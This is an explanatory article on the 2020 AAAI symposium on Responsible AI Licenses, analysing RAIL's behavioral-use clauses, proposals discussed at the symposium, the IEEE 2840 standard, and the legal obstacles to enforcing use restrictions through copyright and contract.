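# The 2020 AAAI symposium on licensing for responsible AI in surveillance, media and security

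## The first Responsible AI License, 2019

On November 11 and 12, 2020, 29 experts and practitioners in AI and law met online to discuss how software licenses could restrict harmful uses of AI. *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2020 Fall Symposium Series* describes the aim as working out which risks and conditions such licenses should address. The organizers came from the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, which had published its first licenses early in 2019. Those licenses departed from the long-standing open source rule that a license may not limit what people use a program for.

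### What a software license permits

Copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it. If the author publishes the code without a license, nobody else can copy, distribute or modify it without risking a lawsuit, according to Choose License's *No License*, a guide page for developers. Mitchell (2016), in *The MIT License, Line by Line*, defines a license as permission from a licensor to a licensee to do something the licensor could otherwise sue over. The permission can carry conditions, so people who give software away for free can still ask for something in return. A licensee who breaks the conditions loses the permission, at least in theory, and can then be sued for copyright infringement as if they had never had a license.

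The common open source licenses impose few conditions. The MIT License, which Mitchell calls the most popular of them, has 171 words. It lets anyone who obtains a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", provided that further copies include the copyright notice and the license text. "Deal in" has no fixed meaning in copyright or patent law, so a court would ask what the parties understood by it, and Mitchell expects the court to find that the language was meant to be broad. The Apache License 2.0, released in January 2004, is longer and more exact. According to the text in SPDX's catalog of standard licenses, it requires people who redistribute the work to pass on the license, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Neither license restricts what the software can be used for.

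The Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licenses, deliberately rules out restrictions on who may use the software and for what. The fifth point of its ten-point Open Source Definition bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth bars restrictions on any field of endeavor, with business and genetic research as the examples. According to the notes in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the drafters wrote the sixth point to stop licenses that shut companies out. The rule also applies outside commerce. The Open Source Initiative tells developers that they cannot stop "evil people" from using their program, because "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Similarly, a license may remind licensees of export law but may not include export restrictions in its own terms.

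A developer who forbids certain uses of their software can't call it open source, at least as the Open Source Initiative defines the term.

### "Good, not Evil"

Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON format for moving data between servers and web pages, had already tried to forbid some uses of software in a single sentence. *The JSON License* (2002) is the MIT license with an added line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford applied it to several widely adopted programming tools, so lawyers had to take a position on it. Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that it was unclear whether Crockford meant the line as a joke, a political statement or both.

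The line is hard to enforce because the license defines neither "good" nor "evil". If a weapons maker used the code, Crockford would have to persuade a judge that the use was evil, and the company could sincerely reply that defending a country is good. In *Good and not Evil* (2019), the licensing lawyer Meeker observed that the license had caused little practical controversy because most users could convince themselves that they were not doing evil. The RAIL organizers later used the JSON line in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) to show how hard it is to write an enforceable license.

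Even a vague term causes problems for people who are careful about following licenses. The Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* classes the JSON license as nonfree because, although the restriction might be unenforceable, nobody can presume that it is. According to Fontana, Crockford boasted that he had given IBM special permission to use one of the tools for evil. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open source projects, barred its projects from any new use of JSON-licensed code after a participant complained that the license was hindering adoption downstream. Projects that already depended on such code got several months to replace it. Neither Fontana nor Meeker mentions anyone whom the restriction kept from doing harm.

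### The RAIL initiative

The founders of RAIL started from the problem that developers often cannot foresee what their code will do in other hands, which "Good, not Evil" does not address. In RAIL's example, the same AI tool can speed up cancer diagnosis and also serve in a powerful surveillance system. RAIL's *FAQ* explains that the licenses are for AI in particular because the same machine learning algorithm, trained on different data, can serve a purpose very different from the one its developer had in mind. Researchers must therefore choose between publishing their code, which gives up control over its application, and withholding it, which holds back science.

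Three of the founders were Danish Contractor of IBM Research, Julia Haines of Google and Daniel McDuff of Microsoft Research. According to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*, the cofounders met in the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy, which Brent Hecht of Northwestern University cochaired. Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, wrote the first two licenses after talking with the group over most of a year. Contractor told VentureBeat that ethical guidelines were "fruitless" in the legal world because nobody can enforce them, and that licenses might be a more grounded way to secure responsible use. Hines was more guarded and expected several legal challenges because the group was using intellectual property and contract law to control behavior.

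Sources disagree about whether the licenses began in 2018 or 2019. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal to 2018, and a later blog post by RAIL dates the first licenses to the same year. The timeline on RAIL's website dates the first prototypes to January 2019, and Contractor, in a post for the OECD, says the initiative began in 2019. Hines's year of conversations probably explains the difference, since the group seems to have worked on the idea during 2018 and published at the start of 2019.

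RAIL offered two sample licenses. The end-user license governs what customers do with a finished software package, and a developer can add it to an existing customer agreement. The source code license governs people who build on the code. RAIL initially intended the licenses for researchers who release code alongside papers at the large machine learning conferences. It discouraged them from writing their own clauses because it thought legal experts should draft anything meant to be enforceable in court.

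### The source code license, step by step

Version 1.0 of RAIL's *Responsible AI Source Code License* is dated February 12, 2019. Anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the license by doing so.

The license begins with each contributor granting the licensee a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive copyright license to reproduce the software, prepare derivatives (works made from the licensed one) and distribute both. RAIL called the license closest to Apache 2.0, and much of the wording matches. But the 2019 license lacks Apache's patent license and doesn't make the copyright grant perpetual or irrevocable. It could hardly be irrevocable, given the termination powers later in the text. RAIL's *FAQ* gives advice on using the license under the label "Open Source licenses", while ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of license texts, classifies it as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *Responsible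 AI Source Code License*. The database's classification is correct under the sixth point of the Open Source Definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of use.

The license also requires anyone who distributes any portion of the software to include a complete copy of the license. It treats modifications and derivatives as part of the licensed work, and using the work means accepting the terms, so the restrictions are meant to apply to each new recipient of the code. Licensees are responsible for their own uses and those of third parties under their control. They are not responsible for unrelated people who receive the code later, who must follow the attached license themselves. RAIL also advised developers to put a reference to the license in every file, and preferably at every function.

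The behavioral-use clauses, the terms that forbid particular uses, fall into four areas.

**Surveillance.** Licensees may not use the software to detect or infer any class or aspect of a person that U.S. federal law protects. A second clause forbids inferring features of a person's identity, such as name, address, gender, race, religion, age, location, employment history and medical conditions.

The license's rule on computer-generated media allows licensees to make realistic synthetic audio or video of people and events if they disclose its origin in a caption, a watermark or a metadata file. Any one of these is enough, so a fake video labeled only in a metadata file that no viewer opens would comply.

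**Health care.** Five of the six clauses concern insurance. They forbid predicting whether someone will file a claim, setting premiums, and denying applications or claims, including for predicted fraud. The sixth forbids diagnosing a medical condition without human oversight. Despite the heading, the insurance clauses are not limited to health insurance, so read literally, they also cover a program that prices car insurance.

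Eight overlapping clauses in the license forbid predicting that a person will commit a crime, has committed one or is a criminal. Several specifically cover predictions from faces. Another clause lists personal data that licensees may not use for these predictions, including family history, social media, heart rate, perspiration and brain imaging.

After a forbidden use, the licensor may end the license, disable the software through instructions already in it or installed later, and take possession of all copies "without demand or notice". The licensor may also require the licensee to return or destroy every copy and certify the destruction in writing. It may release or delete data collected through the software and notify everyone affected. The licensee has no grace period to correct a breach.

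The licensor may also publish the violation on its website for a year. As printed, the notice would include the words "this License was violated by the Licensor", but RAIL must have meant the licensee. The power to disable the software may work for a packaged program, but someone who has the source code can look for the disabling instructions and delete them.

### An age-estimating library under the surveillance clauses

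Take a software library that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face, and suppose its developer releases it under this license.

If a shop connects the library to a camera at its entrance and records the ages of its customers, it breaches the second surveillance clause, which includes age in its list. The wording is about as clear as license terms get, so nobody has to argue over whether profiling shoppers is evil. The clause has no exception for consent, so the shop would be in breach even if every customer had agreed to the camera.

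A phone maker might use the library to enlarge text and buttons when the person holding the phone looks elderly. The second clause has an exception that lets a licensee infer age and medical conditions solely to improve the accessibility of software or hardware. The data "should not be cached or stored" without the licensor's explicit and time-limited permission. The feature itself seems to be allowed, but it is less clear whether a phone that saves the large-type setting overnight has stored data about age. If the maker also counts how many of its users are elderly, the purpose is no longer solely accessibility.

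Another problem is that the exception applies only to the second clause. The first clause, on legally protected classes, has no exception, and U.S. federal law protects age in some settings. Employment law, for example, protects workers aged 40 and over. The text leaves this conflict unresolved, but a judge might well decide that the specific exception overrides the general ban, since the exception would otherwise achieve nothing.

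The third user is a researcher who suspects that the library makes larger errors on darker-skinned faces. To check, the researcher runs it on thousands of photographs of people of known age and compares the errors by group. Each run infers a real person's age for a purpose other than accessibility, so the license, read literally, forbids the audit. Computer-generated faces might avoid this, since they show no actual person, but they would make a poorer test. The researcher could also ask for separate permission, as IBM did with Crockford, but if many contributors each hold copyright in part of the library, that could mean asking all of them. RAIL is unlikely to have wanted this result, since such audits are one way to find out that an AI system does harm.

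The clause describes what the software does, but the harm in the three cases depends on who uses it and why. The shop and the researcher perform the same operation on the same kind of photograph. Crockford's line had the opposite fault, because it addressed the moral question directly but gave no way to answer it. RAIL's list is far easier to apply, but it brings back the problem RAIL began with, that the same tool can serve good and bad ends. Other items raise the same difficulty. The list covers location "at any geographical level", so a program that guesses a user's country to choose a language would seem to be in breach.

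Meeker's November 2019 commentary criticizes ethics-based licenses in general without discussing RAIL, and its objections apply to RAIL unevenly. Meeker doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client whether it complied with the Hippocratic License, which forbids harm in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the RAIL license, a lawyer could answer the shop's question in a minute. Meeker also complained that checking compliance is a burden even for morally upright users, which is harder to dismiss in the cases of the phone maker and the researcher.

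RAIL called the license a first version and its list of restrictions a starting point, and it wanted people who knew the affected fields to help revise them. In the call for papers in its *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020*, RAIL therefore asked for case studies of misuse to inform the next set of licenses.

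## The symposium of November 2020

The RAIL Initiative's call for papers, *Towards Responsible AI in Surveillance, Media, and Security through Licensing*, invited case studies of actual or potential misuse, as well as shorter position papers. Submissions were due in November 2019, and authors had to state whether their expertise was in AI, law or a field that uses AI, such as policing or satellite surveying.

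### What the organizers planned

The call defined its three areas broadly. Surveillance meant the open or covert use of AI models to collect and analyze personal data, whether by individuals, groups, companies or governments. Media meant creating synthetic text, images, video or audio for entertainment, advertising, propaganda or education, and using algorithms to target people with any kind of content. Security meant AI in military and humanitarian systems, a category that includes both autonomous weapons and the delivery of food aid.

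These definitions describe fields of activity but don't distinguish harmful uses from others. Under the call's definition, a hospital that runs a model over its patients' records is doing surveillance. The organizers left that distinction to the meeting, which was to work out what responsible use means in each field, which clauses would express it and how a licensor could enforce them in court.

The symposium's main planned product was a set of use cases, from which RAIL would develop licenses for particular domains and applications. Over two and a half days, participants in each area would work on the most pressing cases, starting with ideas RAIL had gathered from the public, with advice from legal experts.

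AAAI had scheduled the meeting for March 23–25, 2020, at Stanford University, as one of eight spring symposia. Because of COVID-19, AAAI moved it to November 11–12, at first planning to hold it in person in Washington, DC (AAAI, 2020). The participants met online instead. The RAIL Initiative's final schedule covers two mornings, Pacific time, for a total of nine and a half hours including breaks.

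### Who took part

Six people chaired the symposium. They were the RAIL cofounders Contractor (IBM Research), Haines (Google) and McDuff (Microsoft Research), along with Hines of the law firm K&L Gates, who drafted the licenses, Hecht of Northwestern University and Microsoft, and Jenny Lee of Google. Lee joined the committee after the first call went out. In the paper they posted a week before the meeting, the co-chairs list her as a member of RAIL.

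The schedule lists 14 speakers, four of them co-chairs. If the 29 participants include all the speakers and chairs, as they probably do, more than half of them were on the program. Contractor, Haines and McDuff, who wanted the licenses to succeed, also wrote the fullest account of the discussions, which is the symposium's part of the AAAI report by Ahmad and colleagues.

The symposium seems to have had no proceedings volume. In its call for the spring series, AAAI promised published proceedings for a symposium on knowledge engineering but mentioned none for this one, and RAIL's page for the event links only to a slide deck and the organizers' own paper. Two talks by outside speakers have corresponding papers, one that Bogdana Rakova and Laura Kahn finished before the meeting and one that Wenjing Chu published afterwards. Joseph Lindley had made part of a third talk's argument in earlier papers.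 Most of the other talks get about a line each in the AAAI report.

### Harms and legal obstacles

Several speakers dealt with what a license might need to restrict. Francesca Rossi of IBM surveyed current work on AI ethics, and Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, presented recent work on testing AI systems. Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project spoke about AI's role in misinformation. McDuff covered the privacy problems of health-sensing technologies. No scheduled talk was devoted to military or humanitarian systems, although security was one of the three areas in the call.

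Hines and Jim Spohrer of IBM discussed how to get developers to adopt restrictive licenses, and how such licenses interact with legislation and other licenses, including open source ones. Ahmad and colleagues record that the two described these obstacles to licensing, but mention no solution.

The organizers saw one other project, the Montreal Data License, as an ally. It applied the same idea, enforceable clauses against certain uses, to data. Restrictions on data could cover cases that restrictions on code miss. A company that writes its own face-recognition program is not bound by the license on somebody else's code, but it still needs photographs to train the program, and the owner of the photographs can set terms for their use.

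### Agreements that users can check or negotiate

A RAIL license binds the people who deploy software but gives no role to the people affected by it, who usually encounter AI systems through terms of service they can't change. Two of the talks were about giving those people more power.

Rakova and Kahn, both at the consulting firm Accenture, seem to have written their position paper in answer to the call, since their main example repeats its definition of media almost word for word. Rakova and Kahn (2019), in *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective*, find five faults in ordinary terms of service when the service runs on AI:

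- The terms make no allowance for change in people's preferences and identities.
- The company drafts them before anyone knows what the system will do to a given user, who may discover discrimination only after suffering it.
- They do not connect the data a person hands over with the results that come back.
- A user who objects to new terms can often do nothing except leave the platform.
- The terms may differ between countries, but they often ignore the needs of a particular city or community.

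Rakova and Kahn propose adding a set of small programs, or scripts, hosted on an open source platform. The user picks scripts from a list and adjusts their settings. Whenever the AI system produces a result, the scripts can run on the user's device and check that result for some property. The company that runs the system can write scripts, and so can outsiders such as a civil rights organization or a school board. Rakova and Kahn say the user does not have to understand how the system works, just as a shopper does not need a degree in neuroscience to ask a grocery store worker where to find an item.

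Their example is a recommender system, which picks news, films or posts for a user. One script would measure how much effort the user must make before the recommendations reflect a change in taste, and would raise an alarm if that effort exceeded a set threshold. For instance, someone who had watched war films for a year and now wanted comedies could see that choosing thirty comedies had barely changed the recommendations.

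Another script would test privacy by trying to identify the user from the recommendations and other data on the internet. Because it runs on the user's device, it could then check its guess against the user's real identity. A correct guess would suggest that the company had failed to remove identifying details from the data. If the script guessed wrong, the data would not necessarily be private, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

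The scripts can detect a problem, but it is unclear what would happen next. Rakova and Kahn want the agreements to be legally binding, but they leave building a prototype and working out how the agreements fit with existing law to future work. Discrimination would also be hard to detect, because a script with access to only one person's results cannot compare them with anyone else's. Users would have to pool their results, which raises privacy problems.

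Chu (2021), of the technology company Futurewei, cites Rakova and Kahn on the weak position of users in *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* and proposes a much larger remedy. The title of Chu's talk included the word "licensing", but the published version is mainly about terms of service and regulation. In it, Chu thanks the symposium's participants for their feedback.

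Chu starts with identity, because a person who wants to complain about a system or bargain with its owner needs an account that the owner does not control. Chu would let people create as many digital identifiers as they like, without a central authority. Institutions would issue signed credentials to the identifiers' holders. In Chu's example, a college issues a digital diploma to a graduate, who presents it to an employer that screens applicants with AI. The employer can check the signature without contacting the college, and the applicant can withhold details that might bias the screening. Similarly, a customer could prove to a bar that they are old enough to drink without revealing their birthday or address.

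With identities in place, the user and the service could identify themselves to each other, negotiate through machine-readable proposals and counterproposals, and sign a contract that is both a text people can read and a program that carries out the terms. Chu expects something simpler to be enough for most consumers, such as a choice between several versions of the terms or a few optional clauses.

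The audit is probably the part of Chu's scheme most useful for licensing. An authority would check a service against a given rule and issue a credential if it passed, and customers could ask for that credential before agreeing to anything. A licensor could demand the same from a licensee, which would help because licensors who publish code have little idea what anyone does with it. However, the credential proves only that the authority signed it, so a careless audit would produce an equally valid one.

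Chu calls the design a preliminary sketch. It depends on laws that recognize the digital signatures and on companies that are willing to bargain. A provider without serious rivals could reject every counterproposal, so Chu suggests making it easier to switch providers. If people owned their email addresses independently of the provider, for example, they could keep them when they switched, and competition would pressure providers to improve their terms.

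### Two meanings of AI, and Creative Commons

Lindley, of Lancaster University, spoke about an ambiguity in the word "AI". Lindley, Akmal and colleagues (2020) call it AI's definitional dualism in *Researching AI Legibility through Design*. The word refers both to the old ambition of building a machine with general, human-like intelligence and to techniques already in wide use, for example in facial recognition and advertising. They suggest that companies play on the grander meaning when they talk about AI, which distracts people from how widely those companies use the narrower techniques.

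The confusion extends to images of AI. Lindley, Coulton and colleagues (2020), in *Signs of the Time*, searched image libraries for AI icons and found many brains and robots, but few icons that showed what a system does or where it operates.

The ambiguity could cause trouble for license writers, since a clause about "AI" would need to specify which systems it covers. The 2019 license largely avoids this problem because its clauses name acts, such as inferring a person's age, regardless of the technique used.

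Lancaster University lists Lindley's *Definitional Dualism of AI and the Danger of ‘Responsibility by Design’* (2020), which also has a danger in its title, but neither that entry nor the AAAI report explains what the danger was. Lindley later wrote with McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor and Lee, about the adoption of responsible AI licenses.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder presented lessons from research on Creative Commons, a set of ready-made licenses that writers and artists use to let others reuse their work. Ahmad and colleagues do not report what the lessons were. The comparison is reasonable, because some Creative Commons licenses forbid commercial use and so also limit the purposes a work may serve. But that restriction is the same for every kind of work, whereas RAIL was trying to write different restrictions for surveillance, media and security.

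### The brainstorming sessions

On the first day, the participants looked for harmful uses that a license might restrict. The schedule has one hour for this and one hour on the second day for adoption. Ahmad and colleagues count three sessions, perhaps because the closing hour of open questions became the third.

The one reported example is lip-reading software. It can help people who cannot hear, but an employer can also use it to learn what workers say to each other. This second use exposes a gap in the 2019 license. The license's surveillance clauses forbid inferring protected traits and features of a person's identity, and a transcript of a conversation is not obviously either.

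A new clause could close the gap, but it would be hard to word. If it forbade reading the lips of people at work without their consent, a deaf employee who used the software to follow a meeting would need the consent of everyone present. An exception for assistive use would let an employer buy the software as an aid and keep the transcripts. The clause would probably have to restrict what happens to the output, for example by forbidding anyone to store it or use it to manage staff.

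Even so, a license has an advantage here over the schemes of Rakova and Kahn and of Chu, because it at least binds the employer. The workers are not the software's users, so they have no terms with its maker to negotiate and no results on their own devices for a script to check. An audit of the kind Chu describes might also help, if a regulator or a union could insist on one.

On the second day, the participants discussed whether an organization should maintain a standard "use-case library". Each entry would describe a use and include a matching clause that a developer could insert into a RAIL template. Someone releasing a lip-reading program could look up workplace monitoring and copy the clause instead of writing one or hiring a lawyer. If many developers used the same wording, companies would also need to interpret it only once. However, somebody would have to write the entries and keep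 them up to date, and a badly drafted clause would end up in every license that used it.

In 2023, the RAIL Initiative was still looking for volunteers to build such a library. Its *Call for Participation* lists an "Open Library of Use Restrictions", sorted by domain, among the possible projects.

The participants also asked whether a community of developers could help enforce the clauses, alongside copyright and contract law. Ahmad and colleagues give no details, but the later call for volunteers includes one possible form, a public space where people could flag misuse. Publicity costs much less than a lawsuit and might work against a company that cares about its reputation among developers. It would do little about covert surveillance, which the symposium's definition included, because outsiders would not know there was anything to flag.

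The meeting's main product was supposed to be a set of use cases, but the AAAI report contains no finished set. Most of what it records from the second day is questions.

### The IEEE standard

Contractor also presented a project that was further along, a standard for responsible AI licensing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, was developing it under the project number P2840. RAIL had discussed the need for such a standard at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2019. AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) dates the start of the project to September 5, 2019. The working group followed in January 2020, according to the timeline on RAIL's website. Contractor chaired both the working group and RAIL, according to the host of a panel in the Open Source Initiative's *Focusing on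 legal aspects of AI*.

The standard is a specification for people who write licenses, not a license itself. The project's scope included a definition of a responsible AI license and its aims, common terms for the parts of an AI system, and a standard way to refer to laws that apply only in certain places, such as the European Union's data protection regulation. Common terms would help with a problem the 2019 license left open. If one license forbids certain uses of "the software" and another forbids the same uses of "the model", a company that combines the two products has to work out whether the restrictions cover the same thing.

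IEEE's standards body approved the text as IEEE 2840-2024 on November 12, 2024, four years to the day after Contractor's talk (IEEE SA, 2024). The 19-page standard was published in May 2025. IEEE (2025) describes "required clauses", which every compliant license must contain, and additional clauses that a licensor may add. It also sets out what a license can cover, including applications, models and source code. The standard leaves the definition of a license or contract to each country's law.

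As of 2026, IEEE lists the standard as the current revision. A copy costs about $60, while the RAIL licenses are free to read. The price is trivial for a company with a legal department but may well put off the researchers for whom RAIL first wrote its licenses.

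## The organizers' paper on behavioral-use licensing

The six co-chairs posted the first version of *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* on November 4, 2020, and published a revised version in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Contractor and colleagues begin with the point that the ethical guidelines companies and governments had issued for AI can set norms and shape policy but are hard to enforce. New laws were slow to arrive. Software licensing already existed, so developers could immediately write limits on use into their licenses.

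Large pretrained models made the problem more urgent. Few groups had the data and computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, so most people could build on such a model only if its owner shared it and gave up control over its uses.

To show that behavioral-use clauses are practical, Contractor and colleagues derive examples from two kinds of existing document, a declaration of ethical principles and the AI FactSheet. They offer the clauses as illustrations and do not necessarily endorse them.

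### Turning principles into clauses

The principles come from the Montreal Declaration, a general statement on responsible AI. Under one of them, developers must not build AI systems to spread "untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda", and should design them to limit the spread of such material. In the license version, the licensee agrees not to use the technology to enable its distribution. A licensee who discovers that the technology is doing so by accident must take countermeasures, including using human staff.

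The conversion moves the duty from the system's designers to its users and specifies what users should do when something goes wrong. But the clause keeps the declaration's broad wording, so a newspaper that used the technology to summarize election rumors could not easily tell whether it was distributing "untrustworthy information". Contractor and colleagues fault the JSON license's ban on evil for much the same reason.

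Another principle forbids altering a person's appearance or voice to damage that person's reputation or manipulate other people. The matching clause covers only damage to reputation. Suppose a seller makes a fake video of a well-known doctor recommending a useless pill. The seller wants to exploit the doctor's reputation, not damage it, so the principle would forbid the video but the clause might not.

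The transparency clause is much easier to apply. It requires the licensee to tell users when the technology has affected a decision, so a bank that uses the system in rejecting a loan application breaks the license if it doesn't tell the applicant.

### Turning a FactSheet into a clause

Arnold et al. (2019) proposed the FactSheet, a document that describes a particular system, and modeled it on the declarations in which suppliers state that a product meets a technical standard. The developer states the conditions under which it tested the system, how the system may respond to untested conditions, and which tasks people should and should not use it for. Contractor and colleagues propose licenses that would oblige users to follow such advice.

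The paper's simplest example is a weather-forecasting model trained on data from the northeastern United States, which performs very poorly elsewhere. The clause forbids using it to predict the weather outside that region.

The object detector takes more steps. It finds objects in images and assigns each to one of 80 classes from COCO, a widely used collection of labeled photographs. Its FactSheet lists several weaknesses:

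- Poor lighting and low resolution reduce its accuracy, as does noise in the image.
- It may miss a type of object that was absent from its training data, or give it the wrong label, because it has no general label such as "thing" for unfamiliar objects.
- Its developers studied it for gender bias but not for other biases.

Contractor and colleagues reason that the detector is likely to make mistakes on security camera footage, which is often dark and low-quality. They also suggest restricting the detector's use in autonomous agents, such as robots, and requiring derivatives to display the limited set of objects it can recognize.

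The resulting clause bars any use "in the context of law enforcement, security, or surveillance". A licensee who sublicenses the technology for a permitted use must also prominently display all the system's limitations in the new license. The clause does not mention autonomous agents, so a warehouse robot could still use the detector to steer in bad light.

In other respects the clause is broader than the evidence behind it, since it also bars security work with sharp, well-lit images, on which the detector might perform well. A narrower clause could set a minimum resolution and light level. A licensor would have trouble checking either from outside, so the blanket ban, though cruder, is probably easier to enforce.

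A clause derived from a FactSheet also depends on the system being unreliable. If the developer retrained the detector until it worked well in the dark and showed no bias, the FactSheet would no longer provide a reason for the ban, but the detector would be more useful for covert surveillance. The Montreal principles address that kind of harm more directly because they concern how people use a working system.

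The clause for an image-captioning model has a different drawback. The model can describe a scene wrongly, which could endanger a blind person crossing a road, so the clause forbids using it for visual identification by people with impaired vision. Read literally, the clause also forbids a blind person from using the model to sort family photographs.

### A security firm with the detector

A security firm would break the clause if it downloaded the detector and ran it on footage from a client's warehouse to sound an alarm when a person appears at night. According to the FactSheet, the detector is expected to make errors in this sort of use. Contractor and colleagues ask licensors to consider how they would detect a violation, what the consequences should be and how they would enforce the license.

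Violations would be difficult to detect. Contractor and colleagues contrast a photograph on a website, which its owner can find, with spelling-correction software, which someone can use without leaving a visible trace. The detector is like the spelling software because the footage and alarms stay inside the firm. Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licensor could require annual audits or regular reports. That may work with a paying customer who has signed an agreement, but a developer who puts the detector on a public website may not know the firm's name.

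If the developer did find out, perhaps from a former employee, its response should depend on the breach. Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to plan for breaches of differing seriousness and give licensees a way to correct each type. If the firm had not noticed the clause, a warning and a month to replace the detector would probably be enough.

The sample license in the 2022 version doesn't follow this advice. It copies the severe termination powers in RAIL's 2019 license, including a misprint. One of those powers lets the licensor release the data collected through the software. If the developer released the warehouse footage, it would expose the people a surveillance ban should protect.

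If the detector ran on the developer's servers, the developer could enforce the license by cutting off the firm's access. But the firm has its own copy, so the developer would have to sue or threaten to. An independent researcher might not be able to afford that, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge. The warehouse workers would have more reason to object, but they are not parties to the license and the sample text gives them no right to enforce it.

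### What changed in the 2022 version

According to the revised paper, restrictions can work without a lawsuit because large companies have lawyers who check the license of any tool before the company adopts it, and those lawyers may reject the detector to avoid the risk of litigation. This is plausible for a national security company with a legal department, but less so for a small firm whose technician downloads the detector without consulting a lawyer. It does not apply to someone who intends to secretly misuse the software.

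Contractor and colleagues also recognize a conflict with version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open source license that requires people who redistribute code to pass on the freedoms they received without adding restrictions of their own. A developer who builds the detector from someone else's GPL code therefore cannot release it with a ban on surveillance. Apache 2.0 avoids this problem because it lets people put new terms on their derivatives. The conflict limits what code developers can reuse and gives company lawyers another kind of incompatibility to check.

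Another addition concerns power. People who refuse a license's terms lose the benefits of the software, so they may end up worse off. Contractor and colleagues concede that licenses may entrench this inequality, but they argue that behavioral-use clauses at least make the licensor's view of acceptable uses explicit. This helps a developer deciding whether to accept the license, but it does little for the people being filmed, who are never offered it.

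For datasets, the organizers go further and propose that communities whose work supplies the data, such as Wikipedia's editors, could vote on the clauses that govern its use. But Wikipedia already has a license, which its contributors cannot individually change. A restriction on data may also conflict with the looser license of a model trained on that data.

The sample license is adapted from Apache 2.0. Like the 2019 license, it must accompany every copy, and its restrictions extend to derivatives. It contains three of the four clauses from the Montreal Declaration, followed by a note that developers could add more. It omits the transparency clause, which would have been the easiest to check.

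### Copyright as a means of enforcement

Contractor and colleagues say that licensing makes conditions on use "legally enforceable". Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt this. As of 2025, they knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious. For example, licenses for open image generators almost universally prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued website operators over such images in 2024, but none of the licensors had brought a case.

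A licensor could sue for breach of contract, arguing that the licensee broke a promise, or for copyright infringement, arguing that the licensee broke the license's terms and so copied without permission. Copyright is the stronger basis because it also binds people who never agreed to the license.

Open source developers won an important copyright ruling in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Jacobsen had released model-train software under the Artistic License, which let others modify and redistribute it if they described their changes and kept the license information. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008), Katzer did neither. The trial court refused to order Katzer to stop, because it considered the license "intentionally broad" and saw only a possible breach of contract.

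The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set that decision aside. Proskauer's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) explains that the issue was whether the terms were conditions, which limit the permission to copy, or covenants, which are only promises. The legal blog Filewrapper attributes the outcome to the license's wording, which granted rights "provided that" the user met its terms. Under California contract law, those words create a condition.

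The 2022 sample license is less clear. It grants rights "Subject to this License", which suggests a condition, but the restrictions on use begin with "You agree that", which sounds like a promise. Katzer's breaches also concerned how he copied and distributed the code, and copyright reserves both of those acts to the owner, but not surveillance. A court might therefore hold that the security firm broke a promise but did not infringe copyright when it pointed the detector at the warehouse.

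This argument arises only if someone owns a copyright in the detector. Contractor and colleagues assume that a model is intellectual property its developer can license. Henderson and Lemley think that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, probably have no copyright protection in the United States. The U.S. Copyright Office requires human creative control over a work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect instructions for a calculation.

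A licensor could answer that compiled software is also a long series of numbers that people can't read, and courts do protect it from copying. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. They find the other possible bases for a claim weak too:

- **Training data.** A creative selection of data can have its own copyright, but taking nearly everything available on the internet is hardly creative. Even a protected selection would not necessarily give its owner rights in the model.
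- **Accompanying code.** The program that runs the weights is probably protected if people wrote it. The security firm could run the same weights with a different program.
- **Memorized works.** A developer could make a model memorize text that the developer owns, then claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the text.

Henderson and Lemley consider the memorization argument technically dubious and unlikely to appeal to AI companies, since writers and artists use a similar argument against them. European courts have since disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of works. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, a Munich court held that storing a work in a model's parameters can count as reproducing it. London's High Court, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, held that the weights did not contain copies of the works. Neither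 ruling gives developers a copyright in their weights. The Munich ruling might help a developer whose model memorized the developer's own works, but it would help outside copyright owners far more.

### Contract as a means of enforcement

Without copyright, the licensor would have to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that U.S. courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but the Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. The sample license states that anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the license. If the developer relied on that sentence alone, the security firm could argue that it never agreed.

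Users often re-upload models with the license changed or missing, which makes the problem worse. If the firm got the detector from such a copy, it might have no contract with the developer. The developer could sue the person who removed the license, if it could find them, but the firm could keep using the detector. A copyright would have let the developer act against the firm without a contract. The clause that requires every distributor to attach the license is therefore weakest for weights, the part of an AI system that people most want to copy.

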